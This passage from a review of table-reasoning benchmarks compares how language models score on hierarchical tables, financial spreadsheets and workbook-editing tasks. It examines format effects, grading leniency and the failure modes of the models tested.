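| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 51.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | 25.7% |

These models are old, and the set-up probably lowered their scores. Ahmad and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a calculation, so some errors may come from the lack of written reasoning. All the models did especially badly on questions whose answer was an average.

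The tables were also easier to read than the original PDFs because a commercial tool had converted them to HTML and identified which cells each heading covered. The researchers checked over 10% of the conversions and found no errors. They had also left out tables with rare or irregular layouts or poor visual quality.

GPT-4o did much worse with images of the tables than with HTML. Its average F1 score on the four real sources was 68.8% with HTML and 53.7% with images. On the US Census tables, which are the largest, the score fell from 65.0% to 34.8%. The questions and tables were the same, so the gap gives some idea of how much the conversion to HTML helped. But it also reflects how well GPT-4o could read small print in an image, which has little to do with untidy layouts.

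Training on such tables helps small models. After training on HCT-QA's real and synthetic tables, Llama 3.1 8B gained about 24 F1 points on other real tables from the benchmark, but only about 8 on HiTab. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from learning HCT-QA's style of questions and answers.

### FinSheet-Bench: real layouts with invented values

Private equity funds buy companies, try to increase their value and sell them. They use spreadsheets to report on these companies to investors. The spreadsheets have no standard format and are usually confidential, so *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the layouts of eight real ones but replaces all the contents.

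They invented new companies and people, and changed the numbers with random factors. To get a new purchase value, for example, they multiplied the old one by a factor between 0.5 and 2, then by another between 0.95 and 1.05 that they drew separately for each entry. A value of $100 million could become anything from $47.5 million to $210 million. Where the original numbers followed an exact formula, they recalculated the result. Other figures that used to agree may now differ slightly, although the researchers note that real spreadsheets have such inconsistencies too.

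They added rows to each of the eight files, then made two variants of each by removing about a third of the rows and changing the layout. This gave 24 files with 22 to 152 companies each. Each file had up to 22 questions, such as how many companies each fund owns or which company had the highest earnings when the fund bought it.

Ravnik and colleagues converted the spreadsheets to comma-separated text, which removed colors, borders and bold type and kept the content of a merged cell only in its top-left position. In one variant, a tall merged cell and a background color had shown which companies belonged to each fund. After the conversion, the fund's name appeared in only one row and the color was gone. In another variant, the fund names were watermarks behind the cells, and the conversion probably dropped them. That file had only 10 questions, presumably because most of the others no longer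 applied.

The models read the text and answered without running code.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. The three best models together got 93.6% of simple lookups right, 76.2% of questions that needed a calculation such as an average, and 33.3% of questions about the median ratio of debt to earnings. Four of the five best models had a perfect score on questions about the purchase value of a named company, so these models could evidently match a row to a column in an unfamiliar layout.

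The models had more trouble telling where one group of rows ended and the next began. Even the top models scored only 83% when asked how many funds a spreadsheet covered. The three best got 66.7% of the counting questions right, such as how many companies were in each fund. A short program could answer these questions exactly if the spreadsheets had a complete fund column. Without one, a model often had to recognize that a row was a heading or an average instead of a company.

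Ravnik and colleagues suggest having a model first identify the headings and the funds, then copy out each company's values, and leaving the calculations to ordinary code. Asking the model about each cell separately would be even more reliable, but they estimate that a spreadsheet with 100 companies and 15 columns would need 1,500 requests and cost about $100.

The grading was lenient in places. It accepted numbers that were up to 5% off, although the researchers write that a 5% error could misrepresent millions of dollars. The automatic rules also ignored the order of lists, so an unsorted list could pass even for the question that asked for companies sorted by earnings. Language models judged about three quarters of the list answers instead of the rules, and they may have taken order into account.

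*FinSheet-Bench* uses synthetic data instead of private data. *ReasonTabQA* (2026) has 1,932 tables, both public and anonymized industrial ones, including some with several sheets or hierarchical headers. It excludes any table with more than half its cells empty. This is a reasonable quality check, but people often leave rows and columns empty to separate parts of a spreadsheet, so the filter may have removed some of the most irregular layouts.

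### Harder questions and larger tables

A gap between a score on Wikipedia tables and a score on these benchmarks is weak evidence about the effect of layout, because the questions, answer keys and grading rules differ so much. *Beyond Linearization* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.6% on the WikiTableQuestions test set, slightly below the 80.2% that the older Opus 4.6 scored on FinSheet-Bench. If layout explained that difference, Wikipedia tables would have to be harder to read than FinSheet-Bench's private equity spreadsheets.

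Real layouts also tend to come with harder questions. *RealHiTBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 708 tables with complicated structures from 13 public platforms. One table shows how parents spend their time, with separate sections for children of different ages. A question asks for the total time that certain mothers spent on all the children in the table. The answer should use only the section for children under 18, which already includes the younger children. Adding up all the sections would count some children twice. Part of the difficulty comes from the layout, but a model must also notice that the groups overlap, which would be necessary in a flat table too.

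Larger tables are also harder. GPT-4o averaged 56.5% on RealHiTBench tables under 10,000 tokens, 40.0% on those with 10,000 to 20,000, and 30.8% on longer ones. Wu and colleagues tested 127 very large tables separately, so their main scores leave out some of the hardest material. On FinSheet-Bench, the best three models averaged 91% on one file with 13,000 characters and 64% on the longest, with 108,000. But size explains only part of the variation. The average across all the models was 56.8% on a file with 34 companies and 70.7% on one with 114.

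The variants in *FinSheet-Bench* look like a way to separate these effects, since each set comes from the same spreadsheet. The results for the second spreadsheet show why they are hard to interpret:

| Version | Companies | How it shows the funds | Averages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | In a column | At the bottom | 69.5% |
| B | About 59 | In rows between the groups | Removed | 55.2% |
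| C | About 59 | In rows between the groups | Under each fund | 86.2% |

Ravnik and colleagues suggest that version B scored lower than A because it lacks the fund column. But version C also lacks that column, and it scored highest of all 24 files. The averages under each fund in version C may have supplied some answers directly, but they can't explain the whole 31-point gap between B and C. At most four of the 21 questions ask for an average by fund, so the averages could have raised accuracy by at most 19 points. The variants also differ in other columns and in which rows remain, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

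In one version of another spreadsheet, Ravnik and colleagues deliberately misspelled the value "Fund II" as "Fdund II". This seems to have made little difference to accuracy, which was 73.7%, compared with 75.3% and 74.2% for the other two versions. Most of the questions probably didn't depend on the spelling.

Ahmad and colleagues tried to separate the effects with regression, which estimates how scores change with one property when others stay the same. Hierarchical column headers were associated with a drop in F1 of 27 points when every heading had the same number of levels and 31.5 points when the number varied. These estimates are weak evidence because tables with such headers may differ from the others in ways that the regression doesn't capture. The same figures also appear in an earlier version of the paper that used other models, another metric and a different set of tables, so they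 may not describe the current results.

### The same question in different formats

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the question and the table's contents fixed and change only how the table is written. Ahmad and colleagues gave six models the same tables in three text formats. The HTML scores match those for the synthetic tables, so the comparison apparently covers only the synthetic tables.

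| Model | HTML | Markdown | CSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 52.9% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.2% | 45.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.9% | 44.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.4% | 31.1% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 19.1% |

On average, the models scored 7.7 points lower with CSV than with HTML, probably because CSV doesn't record which cells a heading covers. GPT-4o lost only about 2 points, so it could apparently infer most of this from the blank cells. Qwen2.5 72B lost 16 points and went from first place to fourth.

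Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested a GPT-4 model on *RealHiTBench*. On fact-checking questions, it averaged 53.1% with LaTeX (which can record merged cells), 51.2% with HTML and 42.8% with CSV. Both results suggest that Ravnik and colleagues' choice of CSV lowered scores on FinSheet-Bench, though nobody has measured by how much. They chose CSV because it is the usual way to give a spreadsheet to a language model.

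A model may also do better if it describes the headers before answering. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o list each heading with its level and the rows or columns it covers, arrange the headings in a tree, and use the tree to find the relevant part of the table. The full method averaged 63.3%, compared with 55.3% without the tree on the same tables and questions. GPT-4o could therefore work out many of the headers correctly but didn't always do so when it answered directly. GPT-3.5 behaved in much the same way with the sideways Wikipedia tables.

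*RealHiTBench* also includes a task in which models answer the same question about a table and a rearranged copy. GPT-4o scored 63.0% on this task and DeepSeek-R1 82.7%, both by exact match. Wu and colleagues report one score for the task rather than one for each version, and the rearranged copies also have complicated layouts. The task therefore tests whether a model can follow a change in layout, but it does not show how much a simpler layout would help.

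None of these experiments compares an original table with a flat one that has the same contents, but two of the benchmarks already have most of what that comparison would need. Ahmad and colleagues start with a flat synthetic table, compute the answers from it with SQL, and then rearrange it into a hierarchical layout. Ravnik and colleagues extracted the relevant data from each spreadsheet by hand into a standardized table and computed the answer key from that. An evaluator could ask a model the same questions about both versions and subtract one score from the other.

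Even this comparison would need care, because flattening a table can make it much longer. The part of the hospital table shown above has 16 numbers. In a fully tidy version, each number would have its own row with four labels, for a total of 80 entries. For a model that reads tables without code, the extra length might cancel out the benefit of the simpler layout. Joining the labels, so that one column is called "2020, n" and one row "Diagnosis at hospital admission, Other", would remove the hierarchy without adding any rows, much as FinQA did with two-row headers.

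### From answering questions to editing workbooks

People mostly use spreadsheets to build and change things, and some benchmarks test this. SpreadsheetBench (2024) has 912 tasks based on online forum posts, with about 1.4 sheets per file. Its successor, *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026), has 321 tasks that resemble professional financial work, with an average of 11.8 sheets per file and almost 600 cells to change. The tasks include completing a financial model, finding and fixing errors, and drawing a chart.

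Scores on these two benchmarks can't be compared with scores on TabFact, where guessing would score about 50%. For most tasks in SpreadsheetBench 2, a model gets credit only if every cell in the finished workbook matches the answer key, including the cells it should have left alone, so guessing would score almost nothing.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models tested, with 34.89% overall. All of them could run code and inspect the workbook over as many as 50 turns. These are the results for Opus:

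| Task | Necessary changes made correctly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Building a financial model | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50.38% | 12.00% |
| Making charts | – | 62.50% |

For charts, the last column gives the average share of an expert's requirements that each chart met, so the overall score mixes two kinds of grading.

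The gap between the two columns is large because a task with even one mistake counts as failed. The financial models required an average of about 1,165 changes. If each change had the same independent chance of being right, completing 34% of the tasks would require about 99.9% accuracy per cell. Opus's accuracy was just under 90%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain workbooks, which is plausible because a wrong formula can make every cell that depends on it wrong.

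Experts built these complete, consistent workbooks from data in real company filings, then removed parts or inserted errors to create the tasks. Each task had to have only one correct solution, and two other experts checked this by solving it independently. The benchmark therefore has realistic size and structure, but it leaves out a common difficulty of office work, where the purpose of an old spreadsheet may be unclear and several repairs may be defensible.

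Fixing errors was the hardest task because the instructions didn't specify what was wrong or where. Even when formulas displayed an error message such as `#REF!`, which means that a reference is invalid, the best model made only 22.3% of the necessary changes correctly. The cause of such an error can be on a different sheet from the cell that shows the message.

An analysis of Opus's failures found that it most often hadn't inspected the workbook enough or had chosen the wrong cells to change. In one task, it had to fill six groups of empty cells in a bank's financial model. Its formulas were standard, such as dividing total equity by the number of shares to get the book value per share, but they referred to the wrong rows of the workbook, and only 4.1% of the cells it had to fill were correct.
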